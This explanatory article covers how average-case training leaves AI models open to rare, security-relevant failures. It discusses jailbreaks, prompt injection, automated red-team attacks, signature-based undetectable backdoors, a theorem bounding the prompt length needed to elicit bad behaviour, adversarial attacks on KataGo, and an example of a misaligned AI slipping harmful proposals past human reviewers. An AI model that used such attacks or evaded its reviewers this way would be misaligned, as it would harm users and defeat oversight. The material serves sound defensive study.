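# Average-case training and rare, security-relevant failures in AI systems

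## How models are trained on averages, and what counts as a rare failure

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Training adjusts these parameters until the function gives good outputs on a large collection of examples, almost always judged by the average result. In this average-case training, the developer minimises the model's expected loss, or maximises its expected reward, over a distribution of training inputs. Most tests also average the model's score over a sample of typical inputs.

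A model can perform very well on average and still fail badly on a few inputs. This is usually acceptable, as with a translation program that garbles one sentence in fifty thousand. But some failures matter for security or safety even if they almost never happen. For example, a chatbot might give a stranger workable instructions for making a toxic gas, or an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) might forward its user's private mail to someone else. Some of these failures happen by chance, and others happen because someone looked for a way to cause them.

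### Two training objectives, both averages

Training starts from a loss function, a rule that assigns a number to each output according to how wrong it is. In the simplest version a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out what a learner does with it. Inputs x arrive from some fixed but unknown distribution, a supervisor supplies the response y to each one, and the learner picks parameters w for its function f. Ideally the learner would minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over everything the distribution could produce. Nobody can compute that, because nobody knows the distribution. So the learner minimises a substitute, the mean loss over the ℓ training examples it has:

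$$E(w) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} L\big(y_i, f(x_i, w)\big)$$

Empirical risk minimisation trains a model to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Vapnik illustrated it with a neural network that read handwritten digits from US mail. After training on 9,709 examples, the network misread 5.1 percent of the 2,007 test images, or roughly 100, while people misread about 2.5 percent. The network's error rate would be the same whether its mistakes were scattered across all kinds of handwriting or included every 7 written by one person.

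Large language models begin in a similar way. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), averaged over an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers from better to worse. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score for quality. OpenAI then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 customer prompts. The language model answered a randomly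 chosen prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective with its average in plain view:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

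Here D is the set of prompts, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, y is an answer sampled from it, and r is the reward model's score. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have drifted from those of the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how heavily this drift is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and a model trained to maximize the score without it may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

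The penalty offers little protection on unusual inputs, because both the penalty and the reward are averaged over D. If a prompt almost never appears in D, neither term puts much direct pressure on how the model responds to it. The response then depends on how training on other prompts carries over.

OpenAI tested its largest InstructGPT model on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Contractors preferred its answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about 85 percent of the time. They also checked each answer for a list of specific faults, and OpenAI found improvements on some common ones, such as ignoring the instruction or making up facts. But harmful advice and encouragement of violence or self-harm, the listed faults a security team would care about most, came up too rarely in customer traffic for any statistically significant comparison between models.

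Post-training has become much more complex since then. Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of it, with several kinds of reward. The standard objectives are still averages over a set of prompts.

### The tail and the worst case

The tail is the small share of a model's inputs or outputs on which the loss or risk is highest. The size of that share is a choice, such as the worst 1 percent or the worst 0.001 percent. Conditional value at risk is a standard measure of the average loss within the chosen share. The tail depends on the distribution of inputs, so the same model has a different tail when a different population uses it.

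The worst case is the highest loss the model incurs on any input in a stated set, however rare that input is. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts this into a definition of robustness against attack:

$$\mathrm{AdvRobustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathrm{Risk}(a, f)$$

Here sup is the supremum, which for practical purposes is the maximum, and 𝔄 is the set of attacks that the evaluator has decided to admit. The choice of attack does not depend on how likely each attack is. The result does depend on which attacks are in the set, so a worst-case claim about short typed questions guarantees nothing about a model that also reads hundred-page documents from strangers.

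Suppose a model has a loss of 0 on all but one of a million equally likely inputs, and a loss of 1, the highest possible, on the remaining one. Its average loss is one in a million, its average loss over the worst 1 percent of inputs is one in ten thousand, and its worst-case loss is 1.

### Where rare failures come from

Some failures happen by chance, when a user with no bad intent sends an unusual input and the model mishandles it. The world may have changed since training, so that new kinds of input start to arrive. These failures can also happen without any such change. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) points out that a failure with a low enough probability may never occur during training, in which case training doesn't correct it.

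**Unlucky samples from the model's own randomness.** A language model usually picks each next token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, gave this risk a number, the elicitation probability. It is the probability that one fixed query makes the model produce a specified bad behaviour when its answer is sampled:

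$$p(x) = \Pr\big[\,B(o) = 1\,\big], \quad o \text{ sampled from the model's answers to } x$$

B(o) is 1 if the output o shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. They found many queries with a non-zero probability of the behaviour below 0.01, including queries that the model refuses on most tries. If that probability is exactly 1 percent, the model will very probably refuse on a single try, but the chance of at least one bad answer in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, about 63 percent. A single refusal is therefore rather weak evidence that a query is safe.

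Some rare failures come from inputs found by search. A person or program tries many variations of an input and keeps the ones that work. The result may be an input that no ordinary user would type.

Real incidents can involve both chance and deliberate search. An attacker may search for queries with a high elicitation probability, then submit the best of them repeatedly until one produces the failure. Distinguishing the two sources is still useful, because a larger random sample of ordinary traffic will eventually catch failures that occur by chance, but it may never contain an input that only a search would produce.

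### What scale does to a small probability

Suppose a model fails in some serious way on one message in a million, and suppose people send it two billion messages a day. Then

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 2{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 2{,}000$$

failures a day, or one about every 43 seconds. This is an expected count, so it holds even if the failures arrive in clumps. Two billion is not an exotic number either. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, gives about 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone by mid-2025. OpenAI has since passed one billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

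Evaluation sets used before release typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note. A test of 1,000 typical messages has a 99.9 percent chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure. Developers can test far more than 1,000 messages, but some behaviours will still be too rare to measure. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, a method for predicting how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000. At two billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 10,000 times a day.

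### Why an attacker makes frequency irrelevant

The calculations above assume that inputs are drawn from D, but an attacker can choose x directly. If ordinary users never send a certain input, it adds nothing to the expected loss, however bad the model's response to it would be, so a developer who looks only at the average has no reason to fix that response. Once an attacker finds the input, though, they can send it as often as they like, and so can anyone else who gets a copy.

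The best-known attack of this sort on chatbots is the jailbreak, in which a user writes an input that gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts jailbreaks among the especially egregious safety failures of modern language models. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone plants instructions in material that the user's AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the instructions divert the agent from the user's task.

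In red-teaming, defenders deliberately attack a system to find its failures before others do. This helps, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that red-teaming regularly misses failures before deployment. Defenders have the harder task because they want to find every failure, while an attacker needs only one.

Searching for failures has also become easier. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an attacker model, with no human expert in the loop, found failures in both models within days. Opus 4.8 resisted 89 percent of attacks from the family that worked best on it. According to the study, at millions of interactions a day, the remaining 11 percent or so amounts to a steady stream of harmful outputs. But that figure is a share of attacks, not of all messages, so it can't be multiplied by total traffic as in the calculation above.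 The number of harmful outputs depends on how many people attack and how long they keep at it. The study's point that anyone willing to iterate can get such outputs still holds.

The searcher can also be an AI system. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* lists "being optimized against" among the reasons to reason about the worst case. In its example, a team of ten smart people must check the actions proposed by an AI system with bad aims. The system will probably come up with something harmful that all ten miss. How often they would miss harm in a randomly chosen proposal doesn't measure this risk, because the system doesn't choose its proposals at random.

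### Low stakes and high stakes

How much rare failures matter depends on how much harm one failure does. Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and so care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect fresh data and retrain. Average-case training is then enough, provided the objective is good. The developer doesn't have to anticipate tricky inputs. When a new kind appears, the system does badly until the developer retrains it on the new data, but those failures do little harm because each decision has low stakes.

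Christiano gives this a formal shape. Let T be the number of decisions, let ρ be the most that any one of them can change the expected outcome, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining catches up. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than the order of

$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

The shortfall per decision (the total divided by T) shrinks as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many decisions cuts it tenfold. Christiano grants that the bound is proven only for convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, where any local minimum is also the global minimum), which neural networks don't have, but argues informally that something similar should hold for them. The more important condition is that ρk, the total damage the system can do before retraining catches up, must be small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can do irreversible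 harm on a grand scale, ρ is enormous and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

A situation can be low-stakes in this sense and still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world where every big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and things still go wrong because people can't understand what the pieces add up to.

Christiano calls the part of the problem that the low-stakes setting leaves out "handling catastrophes". Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked on this part by testing one approach on a story generator that had to avoid describing injuries to its characters. They define high-stakes reliability as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. Retraining after such a failure can't undo the harm. They also suppose that human labellers could closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not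 the hundreds of millions that follow in deployment.

The same product can have both low-stakes and high-stakes failures. Two thousand clumsy summaries a day are a low-stakes problem that the next round of training can address, but even one set of usable instructions for a chemical weapon is a high-stakes failure. Average performance still matters in the high-stakes setting. A model that refused every request would never cause a catastrophe of this kind, but the definition that Ziegler and colleagues use excludes such a model by also requiring good average performance on the intended task.

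## Why a low average loss leaves rare inputs unprotected

A model can have a low average loss and still fail badly on rare inputs, for several reasons. Rare inputs carry almost no weight in the average, and the training data may contain none of them. Many different models reach the same average loss, and they can behave differently on rare inputs. In spaces with many dimensions, even a tiny set of errors lies close to almost every input. Feedback training makes bad answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them. More data greatly reduces some of these problems but barely affects others.

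### Weight and coverage

If a mistake has a loss of 1, an input type that makes up a millionth of the training distribution adds at most a millionth to the mean loss, and no ordinary test would show the gain from fixing it. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, its score on a test of 10,000 randomly chosen examples typically varies by about 0.2 percentage points by chance, roughly 2,000 times the largest possible gain from the fix.

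The rare type's small weight also affects training. Training adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the mean loss, and each type of input influences that direction in proportion to its frequency. Suppose an adjustment would fix the model's failures on the rare type but raise the loss on everything else by two millionths. The mean would rise, so training would move the parameters the other way, even if the rare type is the one that matters for security.

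A developer can correct the weight by counting a dangerous mistake as, say, 100,000 ordinary ones. But this only works if the dataset contains the input. For a million independent examples, the chance of containing none of a one-in-a-million type is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

If a type of input has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each independently drawn example, about 37 percent of datasets with a million examples will contain none of that type. The training loss on those datasets is the same whatever the model does on the missing type. Multiplying the loss on that type by 100,000 makes no difference, because there are no examples to apply the weight to. A dataset needs about 4.6 million examples to have a 99 percent chance of including the type at least once, and one instance may not be enough to learn from.

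Language models read so much text in their initial training that a one-in-a-million type of input will turn up many times. The later stages, which teach a model how to behave, can use far less data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 customer prompts. A set of that size has a 97 percent chance of missing any given one-in-a-million type.

### Many models with the same score

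If the data don't determine how a model should treat some input, other factors will determine how it does. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, about 30 percent of the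 population is ill at the peak in the first case and about 4.5 percent in the second.

The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made by the training program. Their average accuracy was 75.9 percent on ordinary test photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease, identical except for their random starting values, also differed more from one another on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on images from familiar types.

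Underspecification is a different problem from training data that reward the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had made around suspicious spots. The ink helps any model trained on those images predict the labels, and better images would remove that advantage. With underspecification, the data are compatible with both the right rule and others, and the random seed can determine which one the model learns.

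Pixelated photos are unusual inputs, not attacks, so these experiments don't measure security directly. A mathematical result in the same paper is closer to an attack. For a simplified kind of network, D'Amour and colleagues could choose a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled one model's error but had very little effect on an independently trained model with the same test error. Each model was vulnerable to a different shift, which depended on random choices during training and didn't show in its test score.

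The model results from chance in these cases, but a dishonest developer could choose it deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. It could sell this service to applicants.

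One of their constructions can put such a backdoor into any model. It relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ without the key. The bank therefore could not detect the backdoor with any feasible number of test queries.

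Someone inspecting the model's parameters might still notice this kind of backdoor. For two simple families of models (random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights), however, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that even someone with all the parameters and the training data cannot detect. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

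These results assume a malicious trainer, and they don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. The guarantee against inspection also doesn't extend to the deep networks behind today's language models. But the result about queries shows that no efficient set of tests can certify robustness for every model. Even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could instead deliver a classifier that fails on a near-copy of every input, and no efficient set of queries would distinguish it from a robust one.

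The bank's other options don't require it to detect the backdoor. It could demand cryptographic proof that the company ran the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. It could also add random noise to each application before classifying it, but this helps only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. Training the model a little further may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

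### Errors can be rare and close by

Even when millions of random tests find no errors, a model with hundreds of input dimensions can still have errors close to ordinary inputs, though this is much less likely in two or three dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the high-dimensional case with a toy problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point came from, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points.

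The researchers then searched for errors by starting at a random point on the sphere and moving along it in small steps, each in a direction that raised the network's loss. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is that almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one chooses to put the poles. A cap around one pole that covers just 1 percent of the surface therefore has to reach nearly to the equator, which leaves most points on the sphere close to its edge. And a cap is the best case. Gilmer and colleagues used a known theorem that no other arrangement of errors with the same total area keeps them farther away on average. For error rate m in n dimensions, this maximum average distance is approximately

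$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-m)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the normal quantile, the number of standard deviations below which a given share of a bell curve lies. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives about 0.10. With an error rate of one in 10 million it gives about 0.23. Cutting the errors by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance to them.

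In the toy problem, average loss can also fall while worst-case loss rises. Gilmer and colleagues took a simpler network, whose errors they could calculate from its parameters, and started it at a setting with no errors. Training lowered the average loss because the loss function rewards confidence as well as correct answers. But the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 training steps they could find errors.

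Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, brought the argument to real image classifiers. Take an image that the model classifies correctly and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Let m be the share of these noisy copies that the model gets wrong. If m is below one half, then for any model whatsoever

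$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error} \;\le\; s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-m)$$

The best case is a flat boundary with all the errors on one side. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. For a share m of the noisy copies to land beyond the boundary, the boundary must be s·Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1−m) from the original image. Half of the noisy copies are at least that close to an error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that no other shape with the same share of errors keeps them farther away.

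A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so noise of scale s typically moves it a distance of √150,528 × s, or about 388s. If the model gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most 2.3s. If it gets one in a million wrong, that distance is at most 4.8s. Even at the lower rate, a change about 1.2 percent as long as the typical noise can cause an error in at least half of the noisy copies. Random noise rarely causes the error because it spreads over 150,528 directions and very little of it goes toward the error, while an attacker can put the whole change in that direction.

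The inequality covers noisy copies of an image and doesn't strictly apply to the clean image. For the clean image, the formula is exact only for linear models, but the networks Ford and colleagues tested came close to it. In one example, a classifier mistook 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photo for a miniature poodle. In a linear model with that error rate, the nearest such error would be at distance 0.246 from the clean photo. A search found one at 0.189, and a different kind of error at only 0.024.

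Geometry doesn't make nearby errors inevitable, though. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of the images and lies 6.59 away on average, while a real network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at 1.3. The network's errors could therefore have been much farther away without being rarer. In the sphere problem, the simpler network reached a perfect solution when it started from ordinary random values and had unlimited fresh data. A text prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, so it has no direct equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel. For language models, the geometric argument is at best an analogy, and concern about rare prompts needs other support.

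### Feedback training reweights answers

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the objective described in the previous section, remains one of the standard ways to align a language model, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). Its exact optimum is easy to derive. For a single prompt, the task is to choose the probabilities π(y) of the possible answers, which must add up to 1, so as to maximise

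$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore have the same value λ for every answer:

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta=\lambda$$

Solving for π(y), and choosing λ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

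$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{\,r(y')/\beta}}$$

The optimal trained model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled. An exponential is never zero, so the optimal trained model can still give any answer that the starting model could.

Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer 1 percent of the time and a good one otherwise, and the reward model scores the bad answer lower by 10β. The odds of the bad answer become

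$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times e^{-10}\approx 4.6\times 10^{-7}$$

or about 5 in 10 million. That is a big improvement, by a factor of more than 20,000. Someone who only resampled the same prompt would need about 1.5 million tries for an even chance of seeing the bad answer. A gap of 20β would bring it down to about 2 in 100 billion. For a prompt that the reward model judges correctly, then, the remainder can be very small.

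If the reward model mistakenly scores the bad answer 5β higher than the good one, the same formula raises the bad answer's probability from 1 percent to 60 percent. Such mistakes are more likely on unusual prompts, because the reward model also learned from a limited set of examples.

Real models don't reach this optimum exactly, because training stops early and one set of parameters has to handle all prompts. Developers can also make some answers impossible in practice by having the model skip its least likely tokens when it generates text. But the optimum described by the formula still gives those answers a nonzero probability.

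An attacker can also change the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about how far this can go. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. When the model reads a prompt s, Bayes' rule updates the odds between the two:

$$\text{odds of the bad part after } s=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_{\mathrm{bad}}(s)}{P_{\mathrm{good}}(s)}$$

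Text that is much more typical of the bad part shifts the weight towards it. Let d measure how strongly an average sentence of such text separates the two parts. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average behaviour to within ε of a fixed bad level. The starting weight enters only through its logarithm. If better training cuts α from one in a million to one in a trillion, ln(1/α) rises from about 14 to about 28. The bad part has become a million times rarer, and the prompt needs to be at most about twice as long. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/d sentences. A fixed opening instruction from the developer does somewhat better, since the length needed grows in proportion to the length of the instruction.

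This argument rests on strong assumptions. The bad part must behave badly after every possible prompt, and the two parts must stay distinguishable at a steady rate no matter how long the text gets. The model's parameters must also stay fixed, and no separate filter can read the prompt. The theorem wouldn't apply if α were exactly zero, but the objective above doesn't produce exact zeros.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a small open model from 2023. They couldn't extract the two parts from a real model, so they trained a copy to show the unwanted behaviour and used it as a stand-in for the bad part. A few sentences changed the model's behaviour, about as many as the theory predicted. But the behaviours were fairly mild, such as being disagreeable or expressing anti-immigration views. Nobody knows how well a mixture of two parts describes a current model trained extensively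 against dangerous requests.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that d was about five times as large in the chat model as in the same model before alignment training. Feedback training might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with the right text, though they leave this as an open conjecture.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

The board game Go is a good place to look for an AI system protected by its average strength. Go programs play far better than any human, their opponents can only make legal moves, and they train by competing. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself.

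Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. They then patched KataGo against this attack and trained a new attacker, which won by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It won 95.7 percent of games against the patched version at 4,096 visits per move (visits measure how much the program searches ahead), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits, an unpatched KataGo still lost 72 percent of games.

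The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. Human experts have learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help, and the attack also works on other superhuman Go programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting some of its practice games from ring positions, at first 0.08 percent and later a few tenths of a percent. This directly addressed the coverage problem and worked well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the improved KataGo and against two defences of their own. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

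| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same approach, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Different attackers produced these figures, so the two rows for the nine-round defence don't isolate the effect of extra search. But extra search did help the defender in some cases. The attacker that won 81 percent at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096.

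Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. The nine-round defender beat every earlier attacker, but a new one trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's compute found a variant it couldn't handle. To a human, the variants look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because training only against similar opponents does little to reward exploring such positions.

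They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes much less compute than finding it. In the nine-round training, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore produce a robust Go program, if someone finds a way to generate the attacks with less compute.

### Does good behaviour generalise to unusual inputs?

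One objection to this argument is that models can generalise beyond their training examples. A model that has learned not to help people make poisons can refuse requests in wordings, and perhaps languages, that its safety training never included. If the model has learned the right rule, it will handle rare inputs correctly even when the dataset doesn't include them.

There is good evidence that larger models trained on more data are more robust. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger classifier that had first trained on a much bigger set of images. It beat ResNet-50 by about 10 percentage points on ordinary photos (86.2 against 75.9 percent) and by about 36 points on pixelated photos (55.5 against 19.7 percent), although its developers hadn't trained it specially on pixelated images. More data and a larger model helped most where the smaller model was weakest. Larger studies of scale have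 also found gains in robustness, and recent language models resist many attacks that worked on their predecessors.

But the larger classifier was still underspecified. Thirty versions differed by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photos, but by nearly 2 points on photos with altered contrast. KataGo is harder to reconcile with the objection. It generalises very well to Go positions it has never seen, which come up in almost every game, yet it failed to learn something about rings that amateurs pick up easily.

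Generalisation probably does protect most unusual inputs, which makes chance failures rarer and attacks harder. For a low-stakes product that may well be enough. It protects much less well against someone who deliberately searches for inputs where it fails. The Go and image experiments here date from 2018 to 2024 and used systems very different from today's language models, so they can't show how many such inputs a current model has. The average score can't show this either, so a developer who wants to know has to search for them.

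### What the proof about guardrails does and doesn't imply

In 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a mathematical proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that seemed to give attackers a decisive advantage. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI system disregard them.

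Vassilev (2025) first set out the proof, which adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. If prompts can have any length, a policy blocks infinitely many of them. The proof uses the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n", where x is a blocked prompt. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. If a checker could verify it for one of them, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print that x. For large n, this program is much shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can never verify the statement, even though it is true.

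This argument establishes a limit on what a checker can prove about the lengths of programs. Vassilev also concludes that every policy will miss some adversarial prompts, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. Taken literally, the conclusion is also false, since a guardrail that blocks everything lets no prompt through.

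That counterexample would be useless as a product, and a more careful theorem takes this into account. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. It proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program while allowing every harmless one, for any non-trivial definition of danger that depends on what a program does. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related theorem.

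Real chatbots also accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. If every prompt has a clear verdict under the policy, a complete table of verdicts would be a perfect finite guardrail. Vassilev offers a version of the theorem for this case too, but it again concerns the lengths of programs. The table can't be built in practice because, as Vassilev points out, Earth doesn't have enough resources to go through all the strings that fit into a modern model's input.

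Developers cannot use these theorems to calculate how many harmful prompts a particular guardrail misses, or how much work it takes to find one. Vassilev notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find such prompts, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Help Net Security reports that the aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

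## Setting the requirement: which failure, which attacker, how rare

The requirement that a model be "not dangerous" is too vague to test. To make it precise, a developer has to decide what counts as a failure, who supplies the inputs and which number has to stay small. For example, the developer could try to test whether a stranger with $10,000 and a week could get the model to write working malware.

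### Naming the failure

A good description of a failure is specific enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it happened. "Harmful chemistry advice" is too broad because it covers both a bad tip about cleaning products and a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

The developer also has to say how bad the failure is. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a risk could severely affect public safety and security and the model adds marginal risk. A model adds marginal risk if it gives an attacker more than existing tools would. A model that only repeats the first page of search results adds little, even if those results are alarming.

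Several of the measures below also need a number for severity. If a developer assigns a loss of 0.01 to a clumsy answer and 10 to a leaked password, one leak counts as much as a thousand clumsy answers. The developer has to choose that ratio, because no experiment can determine it. For irreversible harm, it may be better to set a separate limit than to let many good answers offset one disaster.

### Writing the threat model

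The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defines threat modelling as identifying, analysing and quantifying potential security threats, usually with expert advice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker by their goal, their knowledge of the system, the inputs they can supply and whether they move before or after the defender. Its examples are mostly image classifiers, spam filters and voice assistants, but the same description works for language models.

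Chance inputs come from ordinary use and involve no attacker.

A casual user of a chatbot can type anything and see the answer, but knows nothing about the model's parameters and soon gives up. Such a user can still make a model fail. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These people apparently had no expertise in machine learning.

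A funded expert can spend months on the problem and automate thousands of queries. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the expert can study those too. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, from July 2026, separates two kinds of expertise. A professional hacker may know a lot about breaking into networks and very little about getting around a model's safeguards, and a hobbyist may be the reverse. A requirement should state how much of each skill the attacker has.

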